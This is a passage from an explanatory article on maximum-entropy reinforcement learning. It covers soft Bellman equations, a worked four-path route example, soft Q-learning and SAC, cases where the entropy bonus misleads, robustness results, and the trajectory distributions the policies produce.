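# Maximum-entropy (soft-optimal) policies in reinforcement learning and the trajectory distributions they produce

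## Rewards, policies and trajectories: the background

A maximum-entropy policy, or soft-optimal policy, is a rule for choosing actions that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from experience to maximise reward. A soft-optimal policy takes better actions more often but still sometimes takes worse ones, whereas an ordinary optimal policy always takes a best action. A number called the temperature sets how strongly the soft-optimal policy favours better actions. Because this policy gives every course of action some probability, researchers use it to model purposeful but imperfect behaviour, such as drivers' choice of routes. They also use it to control machines.

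### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, a transition rule, a reward function, a discount factor and a horizon. A state describes the parts of the current situation that affect what comes next, such as the junction where a driver's car now stands. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each step, with costs represented as negative rewards.

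A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A trajectory, τ, is the whole sequence of states and actions in one episode, and on a road network it is simply a path. To find the probability of a trajectory, start with the probability of its first state, then multiply in the probability of each action and of each transition along the way:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

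If the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to exactly one next state, so the transition terms all equal one and only the policy's choices matter.

Much of what follows depends on the distinction between policies and trajectories. A policy specifies how the agent chooses actions in every state, including states it may never reach, while a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. When actions have uncertain results, the solution to the problem is a policy rather than a single path, and the path actually travelled is random. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) make this point for shortest-path problems in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*.

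The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Many problems also use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, so that distant rewards count for less. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives an equivalent formulation in which the episode ends with probability 1 − γ at every step and rewards after the end are worth nothing. The horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode, can be fixed or infinite. In route problems, the episode usually runs until the traveller arrives, with no discounting. If the network in such a problem contained a loop with a positive total reward, the traveller could circle it forever and no best path would exist.

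### Entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.33 nats, since most tosses come out as anyone would guess, and a coin with two heads has none. More options allow more entropy: a fair choice among n options has log n nats, so a fair choice among three has about 1.10.

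The causal entropy of a sequence of decisions is the sum of the entropies of the separate choices, each given only what the agent knows when it makes that choice. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, stops on heads, and on tails picks one of three doors at random. The toss contributes 0.69 nats. The choice of door has an entropy of 1.10 nats but happens only half the time, so it contributes 0.55 nats, and the causal entropy is about 1.24 nats.

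### Four paths and the ordinary solution

Take a traveller who starts at a point S and wants to reach a goal. Moving from S to A costs 2, and one corridor leads from A to the goal at a cost of 2. Moving from S to B also costs 2, and from B three corridors lead to the goal at a cost of 3 each. Nothing is random except the traveller's own choices, and there is no discounting. Four trajectories are possible:

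| Trajectory | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| S, A, goal | −2, −2 | −4 |
| S, B, first corridor, goal | −2, −3 | −5 |
| S, B, second corridor, goal | −2, −3 | −5 |
| S, B, third corridor, goal | −2, −3 | −5 |

Anyone can read the best path off this table. In a real city nobody can write the table down, because the number of paths explodes, and the standard remedy is to work with states instead. The value V(s) of a state is the best return the agent can still collect from there. Values obey the Bellman equation, which for deterministic dynamics without discounting reads

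$$V(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + V(s') \,\big], \qquad V(\text{goal}) = 0$$

where s′ is the state to which action a leads. (With random transitions, the expected value of the next state takes the place of V(s′).) The equation works because any stretch of an optimal path, from some point on the path to the end, must itself be optimal.

We compute the values backwards from the goal. The only corridor from A gives a reward of −2, so V(A) = −2. All three options at B give −3, so V(B) = −3. At S, going to A gives −2 − 2 = −4 and going to B gives −2 − 3 = −5, so V(S) = −4. The hard-optimal policy, which maximises only expected return, always goes to A.

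This backward calculation is dynamic programming, and it requires full knowledge of the transitions and rewards. Reinforcement learning algorithms solve the same equation from sampled experience, so they can be used where someone can build a simulator but cannot write down the rules (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). However, they lose much of the convergence guarantee that exact dynamic programming has.

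### What "always go to A" leaves out

The hard solution is good advice for the traveller, but it leaves out much of how travellers behave.

The policy is the same whether B is worse by 1 or by 1,000. The gap appears in the intermediate calculation (−4 against −5) but is lost when the maximum keeps only the larger value. The number of corridors is lost too. V(B) would be −3 with one corridor or with three hundred, although if travellers' tastes varied slightly, more of them would surely go through B in the second case.

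The Bellman equation also doesn't determine how a policy should break ties. At B all three corridors are equally good, so every way of dividing travellers among them is optimal. If the corridor from A cost 3 instead of 2, all four paths would tie and every policy would be hard-optimal.

For anyone working with data, the most serious problem with the hard-optimal policy is that it gives probability zero to every path through B. Suppose 999 recorded trips go through A and one goes through B. That one trip makes the probability of the whole record zero. Changing the assumed costs until A and B tie would allow both routes, but it would not explain why 999 trips went through A. More generally, Zimmermann and Frejinger note that with noisy observations there may be no informative set of costs that makes all the observed paths optimal, and a solution that does exist may be useless, such as a cost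 of zero on every road.

Real drivers often depart from the best route. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tracked 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and tested several route models on 7,403 trips. The fastest route, based on estimated road speeds, covered at least 90% of the driven distance in 43% of trips. Using costs fitted to the drivers' own behaviour raised that to 53%. Even with the fitted costs, a model that allowed only the single best route would have given zero probability to at least 47% of the trips. Not all of those trips were mistakes by the drivers. The GPS data were sparse, and the model's 22 road features would not capture a passenger's wishes or a traffic jam. A model of behaviour still has to give such trips some probability.

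### The maximum-entropy objective

The remedy is to change what the policy maximises. Instead of expected return alone, the soft-optimal policy maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

which is the expected return plus α times the causal entropy. The temperature α is an exchange rate: it is the amount of reward that one nat of randomness is worth. At α = 0 the ordinary problem comes back.

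Three simple policies for the four-path example show what the temperature does.

| Policy | Expected return | Causal entropy (nats) | Objective at α = 0.1 | Objective at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −4 | 0 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Fair coin at S; at B, a random corridor | −4.5 | 1.24 | −4.38 | −3.26 |
| Always B, then a random corridor | −5 | 1.10 | −4.89 | −3.90 |

At the low temperature, always going to A scores higher than the other two policies. At α = 1, the coin-tossing policy scores highest by a wide margin, and always going to B scores higher than always going to A because only B offers a choice. The coin-tossing policy begins to outscore always going to A at a temperature of about 0.40.

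None of the three is exactly soft-optimal at either temperature. For any α above zero, the best policy gives all four paths some probability, because putting a small enough probability on an unused path raises the entropy bonus more than it lowers the expected reward. This policy comes from solving a modified Bellman equation in which a smooth function replaces the maximum. In a deterministic, undiscounted problem like this one, the probability of each path under this policy depends only on its return.

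The soft-optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so multiplying every reward and the temperature α by ten leaves the policy unchanged. Levine therefore omits the temperature and scales the rewards instead. He recovers the ordinary problem in the limit of infinitely large rewards.

Gleave and Toyer mention a game-theoretic justification for using entropy, rather than some other method, to spread out the choices. If several probability distributions fit the data and an adversary may pick the true one, predicting with the highest-entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens. This is a good argument for a cautious forecaster, but it isn't evidence that people's minds contain an entropy bonus, and Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn against inferring one from the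 other. In their account, the entropy can represent preferences the analyst can't observe, limited precision in the person choosing, or a device the modeller added on purpose, and these interpretations have different consequences when circumstances change. For example, if the city puts up better signs, someone who goes through B because a friend lives there will keep doing so, while someone who goes that way because they misjudged the distance may stop.

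### Where the idea came from

The oldest strand of this work comes from transport planning. Dial (1971), in *A probabilistic multipath traffic assignment model which obviates path enumeration*, spread traffic over many routes without listing them. Zimmermann and Frejinger credit this work with the key idea behind later models in which travelers choose a path one road at a time. Florian and Fox (1976), in *On the Probabilistic Origin of Dial's Multipath Traffic Assignment Model*, interpreted Dial's procedure as a model of probabilistic choice. They also traced some of its odd results to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom under which adding a new option never changes the relative odds of the old ones. In the four-path example, if the three corridors from B were really one road with three lanes, a model of this kind would still count them as three separate paths, which would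 raise the probability of going to B.

Control theorists reached similar mathematics by looking for problems that are easy to solve. In 2005 Kappen published *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* and *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*. The second paper shows that, for a class of noisy systems, a change of variable makes the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation, normally nonlinear, linear. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* did the same for discrete states in 2006. Todorov penalized the controller for pushing the system away from its uncontrolled behaviour, and measured the push by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With that penalty, exponentiating the value function makes the Bellman equation linear.

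"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ziebart et al., 2008) applied the maximum-entropy principle to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This problem has no unique answer, because many reward functions, including a reward of zero everywhere, make the same behaviour optimal. Ziebart and colleagues considered only distributions over paths that matched the average features of the observed taxi routes, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and chose the one with the highest entropy.

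Their method was exact only for deterministic problems. With random transitions, the entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced trajectory entropy with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two entropies are equal when the dynamics are deterministic, as in the four-path example.

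Transport researchers had meanwhile developed the recursive logit model, which Fosgerau and colleagues published in 2013 and which Zimmermann and Frejinger identify as equivalent to the 2008 model. It instead assumes that the traveller always chooses the option with the highest value, but that the analyst cannot see everything that matters to the traveller and represents the unseen part as random noise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows how the two models are connected. If independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) is added to the value of each option, the probability that an option has the highest total is proportional to the exponential of its original value. An analyst who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell this traveller from one who randomises for an entropy bonus.

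Deep learning made the method usable on problems with far too many states to list in a table. Soft Q-learning in 2017 and soft actor-critic in 2018 trained neural networks to approximate the soft-optimal policy and its values. For inverse reinforcement learning, Gleave and Toyer report that guided cost learning and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning scaled the approach to simulated robots with continuous movements. Levine's review connects this work and lists the names the idea had acquired by then, including Kalman duality, KL-divergence control and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. He writes that the derivations differ but the underlying framework and objective are the same.

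## Computing the soft-optimal policy

A backward pass from the goal gives the soft-optimal policy, just as it gives the hard-optimal one, except that the value of each state also includes the entropy bonus.

### The soft Bellman equation

Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and behaving soft-optimally afterwards. It counts the immediate reward, all later rewards and all later entropy bonuses. Suppose the agent already has these numbers for one state. It then needs the distribution that maximises

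$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\log \pi(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

subject to the probabilities adding to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability must equal the same constant λ, the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint:

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a\mid s) - \alpha = \lambda$$

So log π(a|s) is Q(s,a)/α plus a constant that is the same for every action. Exponentiating and normalising gives the softmax:

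$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\alpha)}$$

To find what this distribution is worth, define the soft value as α times the logarithm of the denominator:

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha\big)$$

The second formula rearranges to Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) = V(s) for every action. A worse action has a lower Q, but the policy takes it less often, and the larger bonus exactly makes up the difference. The quantity in square brackets in the objective therefore equals V(s) for any action, so its average is also V(s).

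Levine uses an identity that confirms this is the maximum. With the temperature written in, any distribution π scores

$$V(s) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \text{softmax}\big)$$

where the second term is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the softmax. That divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the softmax is the only maximiser.

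With n actions, the log-sum-exp exceeds the largest Q by at most α log n. The excess is small when one action is far better than the rest, equals α log n when all n tie, and vanishes as α goes to zero.

What remains is to link one state to the next:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) calls this the soft Bellman equation. Any discount factor multiplies the expectation, so it shrinks later entropy bonuses along with later rewards.

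When the dynamics are random, weighting every trajectory by its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its return, and then working backwards, mistakenly gives α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)] in place of the plain expectation E[V(s′)]. Levine shows that this version is optimistic, because one very good outcome dominates the average however bad the others are. For example, if an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth −100, its expected next value is −50, but the optimistic formula gives −0.69 at α = 1. This amounts to assuming that the agent can influence random outcomes. Levine corrects the error by holding the dynamics fixed and optimising only the policy, which restores the plain expectation.

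### Soft value iteration

When the transitions and rewards are known and the states fit in a table, the following procedure computes the policy.

1. Set V(goal) = 0 and give every other state any finite starting value, such as zero.
2. For every state and action, compute Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], with γ = 1 if there is no discounting.
3. For every state other than the goal, find the largest of its Q-values and call it m.
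4. Set V(s) = m + α log Σ exp((Q(s,a) − m)/α).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no value changes by more than a chosen tolerance.
6. Set π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

Steps 3 and 4 are the log-sum-exp trick. Subtracting m inside the exponential and adding it back outside leaves the exact answer unchanged but prevents numerical underflow and overflow. At α = 1, a route with a total reward of −1,000 contributes exp(−1000), which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. If every term rounds to zero, the logarithm of the sum is minus infinity. Large positive values overflow, and exp(710) is already too large for double precision. After the subtraction, the largest term is exactly 1, so the sum lies between 1 and the number of actions.

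Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the iteration converges to the soft-optimal values in the discounted case. If the problem has no loops, one sweep is enough, provided it updates each state after all the states that can follow it.

Without discounting, loops need more care than in the ordinary problem. Suppose a state offers an exit and two different loops back to itself, each with a reward of −1. The ordinary problem has a solution because every loop loses reward. In the soft problem, choosing at random between the two loops earns a bonus of α log 2 per lap. Once α exceeds about 1.44, this bonus exceeds the lost reward, so the agent gains by looping forever and the soft value is infinite.

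### The four paths at a temperature of one

In the four-path example, set α = 1. State A has a single corridor, so there is no choice and no bonus, and V(A) = −2. At B the three corridors tie at −3, so V(B) = −3 + ln 3 = −1.90, against −3 in the hard solution. One step further back,

- Q(S,A) = −2 + V(A) = −4
- Q(S,B) = −2 + V(B) = −5 + ln 3 = −3.90
- V(S) = ln(e^−4 + e^−3.90) = −3.26

The softmax gives A a probability of 0.475 and B a probability of 0.525. The fair-coin policy, which also scored −3.26 to two decimals, is only 0.001 below the optimum.

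The soft-optimal traveller thus goes to B slightly more often than to A, although the best trajectory runs through A. That trajectory is still the most likely of the four, with a probability of 0.475 against 0.175 for each path through B. The traveller chooses B more often because B's soft value sums over three decent continuations, while A has only one. A traveller who always took the more probable action would therefore go to B and miss the most likely path.

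Whether the soft-optimal policy favours A or B depends on the temperature α. The three corridors add α ln 3 to the value of B, and A's return is higher by 1, so the two values are equal at α = 1/ln 3 ≈ 0.91. The soft-optimal policy favours B above that temperature and A below it, where it agrees with the hard-optimal policy.

### Two lookalikes

Two other rules also produce randomised behaviour centred on the best action, and people easily mistake them for the soft-optimal policy.

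One is a softmax over hard Q-values, known as Boltzmann exploration. It solves the ordinary Bellman equation, then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). Haarnoja and colleagues point out that this rule spreads out the choice at the current step but doesn't steer towards states where the agent will have more choice later. In the example, the hard values at S are −4 and −5 however many corridors there are, so the rule never prefers B.

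| Temperature | Probability of A, soft-optimal | Probability of A, softmax over hard values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.881 |
| 0.91 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.525 |

As the temperature grows, the soft-optimal policy's probability of choosing A approaches one quarter, which makes all four paths equally likely. Under the softmax over hard values, it approaches one half. At α = 1, the soft-optimal policy makes the path through A e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as any single path through B, which is the ratio a difference of 1 in return should give. Under the softmax over hard values, the ratio is 8.2, because B gets no extra probability for having three corridors, and its probability is then split among them.

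The other policy that can be mistaken for a soft-optimal one is a hard-optimal policy with random errors. The agent usually takes the best action but, with some fixed probability, picks one at random, so a disastrous action is as likely as a slightly inferior one. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, illustrate the difference with a simulated agent that has to cross a plane while avoiding penalized regions. The soft policy was nearly deterministic close to these regions and became more random in the second half of the route, where deviating reduced the reward little. When they added a new obstacle for the evaluation, the soft policy often got around it, while the ordinary policy always hit it. With Gaussian noise added to its actions, the ordinary policy also got around the obstacle, but it entered the penalized regions.

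The choice between soft and hard values can also change which action a planner recommends. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) studies planners that simulate many possible futures before recommending an action. Its example is a chain of ten states. In each state the agent can stop and collect a reward, which is 0.9 in the first state and falls by 0.1 with each state after it, or it can move on. Moving on from the tenth state gives a reward of 0.5. The best plan is to stop in the first state. At α = 1, however, stopping there has a soft value of 0.9, while moving on has a soft value of 2.74 because it leads to ten possible endings, even though none gives a reward above 0.8. MENTS, an existing planner that uses soft values, therefore recommends moving on, and running it longer doesn't change the recommendation.

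Painter and colleagues prove that the error disappears when the temperature α is at most Δ/(3H log n), where Δ is the smallest non-zero gap between the hard values of two actions in the same state, H is the horizon and n is the number of actions. This bound is cautious, since it gives about 0.15 for the four paths, where any temperature below 0.91 would work. In their experiments, a low temperature fixed the modified chain. But on the original chain, where the final reward is 1 and the agent should go all the way, it made the planner explore too little to find that reward. One of their remedies deliberately uses the first lookalike, a softmax over hard values, for exploration. The planner then recommends the action with the highest hard value, and this converges to the right answer at any temperature.

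### Large and continuous problems

A robot arm has infinitely many states and actions, so no table can hold its values. With continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum in the log-sum-exp, and entropy measures how widely the action distribution is spread. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative when w is less than 1. An algorithm for such problems has to estimate Q without visiting every state, approximate the integral, and sample actions from a softmax distribution that may have a complicated shape.

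Soft Q-learning, the method of Haarnoja and colleagues, does this with two neural networks. The first estimates Q(s,a). As the agent acts, the algorithm stores each state, action, reward and next state in a memory, then repeatedly draws batches from it and adjusts the network so that Q(s,a) moves towards r + γV(s′). To estimate V(s′) it samples actions from some distribution q and computes

$$V(s') \approx \alpha \log\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(Q(s',a_i)/\alpha)}{q(a_i)}$$

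Dividing by q corrects for q producing some actions more often than others. The best choice for q is the soft-optimal policy, because the ratio is then exp(V(s′)/α) for every action and a single sample gives the exact answer.

The second network turns random noise into actions. The algorithm trains it by nudging sampled actions towards higher Q while a repulsive term pushes them apart. Without the repulsion, the samples would all collapse onto a peak of Q and the method would closely resemble DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns one action per state. In a test with four equally good goals around a starting point, soft Q-learning produced trajectories to all four, whereas DDPG's trajectories went to only one, picked at random. Soft Q-learning also helped with exploration. In one task, a simulated snake earned reward for swimming in either direction, with a large bonus past a finish line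 ahead. Every soft Q-learning run found the bonus, while 20% of the DDPG runs settled on swimming backwards.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) simplifies the sampling. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a combination of earlier components, including a memory of past experience, an entropy bonus and an actor–critic structure, which pairs a policy network (the actor) with a value network (the critic). The actor outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and the algorithm squashes the sampled action into the allowed range. Since Q − α log π equals V for every action under the exact soft-optimal policy, SAC can sample one next action a′ instead of computing the integral. It moves the critic towards r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], using the lower of two Q estimates. It then adjusts the actor to raise the average of Q − α log π, which brings the Gaussian closer to the softmax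 in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Even the closest Gaussian may fit the softmax poorly, because a Gaussian has only one peak. If a tree stands in the road, steering left and steering right are both good and driving straight on is terrible, so the softmax has two peaks with a gap between them. A single Gaussian must either put probability on driving straight on or leave out one side. SAC's loss heavily penalises probability on bad actions, so SAC tends to leave out a side, and the model then loses a whole family of good trajectories that the soft-optimal policy would use. In the four-goal test, the best distribution at points between two goals also had two peaks.

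The limitation doesn't apply when the actions form a short list, because a network can output a separate probability for each one. It also doesn't apply when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, because the softmax is then itself a Gaussian, centred on the hard-optimal action.

### When the entropy bonus misleads

The traveller who prefers B loses at most 1 unit of return. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that the same effect can cause much larger losses.

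The first example is a toy problem in which every action is a number between −1 and 1. At the start, negative numbers lead to a good state and all others lead to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 end the episode with a reward of 1, and all others end it with a reward of −20. In the bad state, every action ends the episode with a reward of −1. To maximise return, an agent should go to the good state and then choose an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

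With α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the soft value of heading for the good state is −0.603, and for the bad state it is −0.304. The bad state's value is higher because its range of acceptable actions is ten times as wide, which adds ln 10 = 2.30 at this temperature, while the good state's advantage in reward is only 2. The penalty of −20 has almost no effect on this difference, since a soft-optimal agent in the good state would incur it less than once in a hundred million attempts. Below a temperature of about 0.87, the good state has the higher soft value.

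Zhang and colleagues found that SAC learned to aim at the middle of the range leading to the bad state, and they report that almost all its trajectories ended there. They ran PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, without an entropy bonus, and it learned to go to the good state. The exact soft-optimal policy would choose the bad state only about 57% of the time, so the objective alone doesn't account for SAC's result. The Gaussian seems to strengthen the preference for the bad state. At the good state it has to stay very narrow to keep its tails away from the −20, so it has even less entropy there than the exact policy would. With the Gaussians that SAC learned, the two values are about −1.70 and −0.49.

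Their main theorem generalises the toy example to any problem with continuous actions. For any state s, the construction inserts a new state between s and each state that can follow it. In the new state, one range of actions leads on as before and another ends the episode. Choosing the widths of the two ranges and the reward for ending can give the inserted state any soft value. A wide range of actions leading to a poor ending raises this value, and a narrow range leading onwards lowers it. The soft-optimal policy at s can therefore be made any distribution without changing the policies at the other original states. With a suitable reward for moving on, the hard-optimal policy doesn't change either. Applying the construction at every state gives a problem whose soft-optimal policy does as badly as the worst policy in the original problem, although the best achievable return is unchanged.

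This result concerns the objective, so more data or better exploration wouldn't help. But it uses problems constructed to make the objective fail at a given temperature, so it doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on six simulated control tasks, using five random seeds. SAC did worse on three tasks that need precise control (keeping a fast vehicle on a track, flying a quadrotor along a path, and walking with a four-legged robot). It did better on the other three (balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall, and Hopper, a standard task with a one-legged robot). On the quadrotor task, SAC learned well with simplified dynamics but always failed with realistic ones, where PPO could succeed.

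SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so the comparison alone can't show that entropy is to blame. A modified SAC provides a better test. This version, SAC-AdaEnt, learns one set of Q-values with future entropy bonuses and another without. Where the two disagree strongly about the actions at a state, it trains the policy on the values without the bonuses. Zhang and colleagues give these average returns, with standard deviations, and higher is better:

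| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The change improved the average on both precision tasks for both algorithms, which supports their explanation. The evidence isn't overwhelming, because SAC's gains on the vehicle and the quadrotor are each smaller than one standard deviation of the original SAC results. But the vehicle's learned values do show the mechanism. When the car was about to leave the track, the values without entropy were highest for a small region of steering and braking that would bring it back, and PPO had learned such an action.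 The values with entropy were higher for actions that took the car further off the track.

The same distortion helped in Hopper. It led SAC to lean forward riskily at a stage when its own value estimates without entropy favoured a steadier pose, and this made higher rewards possible. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't conclude that maximum-entropy methods are unsuitable for control. They also don't offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because properly comparing the values with and without entropy requires good estimates across the whole range of actions, which is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

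### What the entropy bonus protects against

Eysenbach and Levine give the best theoretical reason to want the entropy bonus anyway. They consider an adversary that can alter the rewards after the agent has fixed its policy, and prove that the maximum-entropy objective at α = 1 equals the policy's expected return under the worst reward function in a certain set. That worst reward function is r(s,a) − log π(a|s), which adds least to the actions the policy uses most and adds nothing if the policy is deterministic.

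Their main theorem concerns altered dynamics, and it is weaker. It requires positive rewards, and the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + H\big[s' \mid s,a\big]$$

Here T is the number of steps and the last term is the entropy of the next state. For every altered dynamics p̃ in a set around the true dynamics p,

$$J(\pi;\tilde p, r) \;\ge\; \exp\big(J(\pi; p, \bar r) + \log T\big)$$

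where J is the maximum-entropy objective under the given dynamics and reward. Raising the right-hand side raises a floor under the worst case. The size of the set is at least the policy's total entropy, so a higher temperature protects against larger changes. But Eysenbach and Levine state plainly that the method is not robust for the reward it trains on. The traveller's costs, for example, are negative and have no logarithm, so the theorem doesn't apply to the four-path example as it stands. The pessimistic reward is also hard to compute unless the environment is equally noisy everywhere.

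The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem alone would suggest. In *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems*, a plain-language account of the work, Eysenbach (2021) describes training simulated robots to insert a peg into a hole, then searching for the displacement of the hole that hurt each policy most. The ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both always succeeded when the hole moved by up to 1 cm. With shifts of up to 2 cm, the ordinary policy almost never succeeded, while the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95% of trials. Neither could do the task with larger shifts. In another test, which knocked a puck out of place mid-episode, only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with the bigger knocks. Eysenbach doesn't claim that the method beats algorithms designed for robustness, only that it is much simpler.

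These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who judge a policy on the problem it was trained for, where any reward given up for entropy is a loss. Eysenbach and Levine judge it on a changed problem, where having several ways to succeed can help. If someone closes the corridor from A, every hard-optimal traveller gets stuck, but only 47.5% of soft-optimal ones do at α = 1. However, the entropy bonus depends only on how widely the agent spreads its actions, even if they all lead to the same place. In the toy problem's bad state, every action ends in the same reward of −1, so varying its actions there gives the agent the full bonus but no protection.

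## Turning the policy into a distribution over trajectories

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, but someone explaining behaviour usually wants the probability of a whole route, or the chance that a traveller passes a particular junction. We get the probability of a route by multiplying the action probabilities along it. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the soft values of the intermediate states cancel in this product, so the probability of a route from a given start state depends only on its return.

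### The formula and its proof

Take a trajectory that starts at s₀ and reaches the goal after T steps. Each transition has probability one, so only the action probabilities count. Write r_t for the reward at step t. The soft-optimal policy satisfies

$$\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Now add this up over all the steps. The value of every intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. Only the values of the first and last states survive:

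$$\alpha \log p(\tau) = R(\tau) + V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

where R(τ) is the return. The goal has a value of zero, so

$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau)/\alpha)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \exp(V(s_0)/\alpha)$$

Trajectories that the dynamics don't allow have probability zero. If the policy always reaches the goal eventually, the probabilities of the complete trajectories add to one, so Z must equal the partition function, which is the sum of exp(R(τ)/α) over all possible complete trajectories. The backward pass that computes V(s₀) therefore computes this sum without listing the trajectories.

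In the four-path example at α = 1, the weights are e^−4 = 0.0183 for the path through A and e^−5 = 0.0067 for each of the three paths through B. The four weights add to 0.0385, whose logarithm is −3.26, the soft value of S. Dividing each weight by this sum gives probabilities of 0.475 for the path through A and 0.175 for each path through B, which match those computed earlier from the policy.

If two trajectories have returns R₁ and R₂, the ratio of their probabilities is exp((R₁ − R₂)/α), regardless of which other trajectories exist. The distribution therefore satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Dial's traffic model does. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, even if one involves a single decision and the other a hundred.

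Levine reaches the same result by starting with a target distribution in which trajectories have weight exp(R(τ)), then looking for the policy whose trajectory distribution is closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising expected reward plus the entropy of the action choices. With deterministic dynamics, the divergence can reach zero, so the soft-optimal policy reproduces the target exactly.

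The formula applies only to trajectories from the same starting state, because each starting state has its own Z. Gleave and Toyer, who prove it at α = 1, assume a fixed start for this reason. If half of all travellers start at S and half at A, the trip from A to the goal has probability 0.5 and the trip from S through A has probability 0.24. The ratio is 2.1, whereas applying the formula to their returns of −2 and −4 would give e² = 7.4.

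Computing log p(τ) from the return also requires exact soft values. A neural network's estimates don't quite satisfy the soft Bellman equation, so each step adds a small error to the sum. Errors of 0.01 per step, always in the same direction, add up to 2 over 200 steps. At α = 0.2, that changes log p(τ) by 10, or p(τ) by a factor of about 22,000. With a learned policy, multiplying the actual action probabilities is safer than using the return.

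### What discounting leaves behind

With a discount factor, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s′). An intermediate state's value now enters the sum as γV and leaves it as V, so the two no longer cancel:

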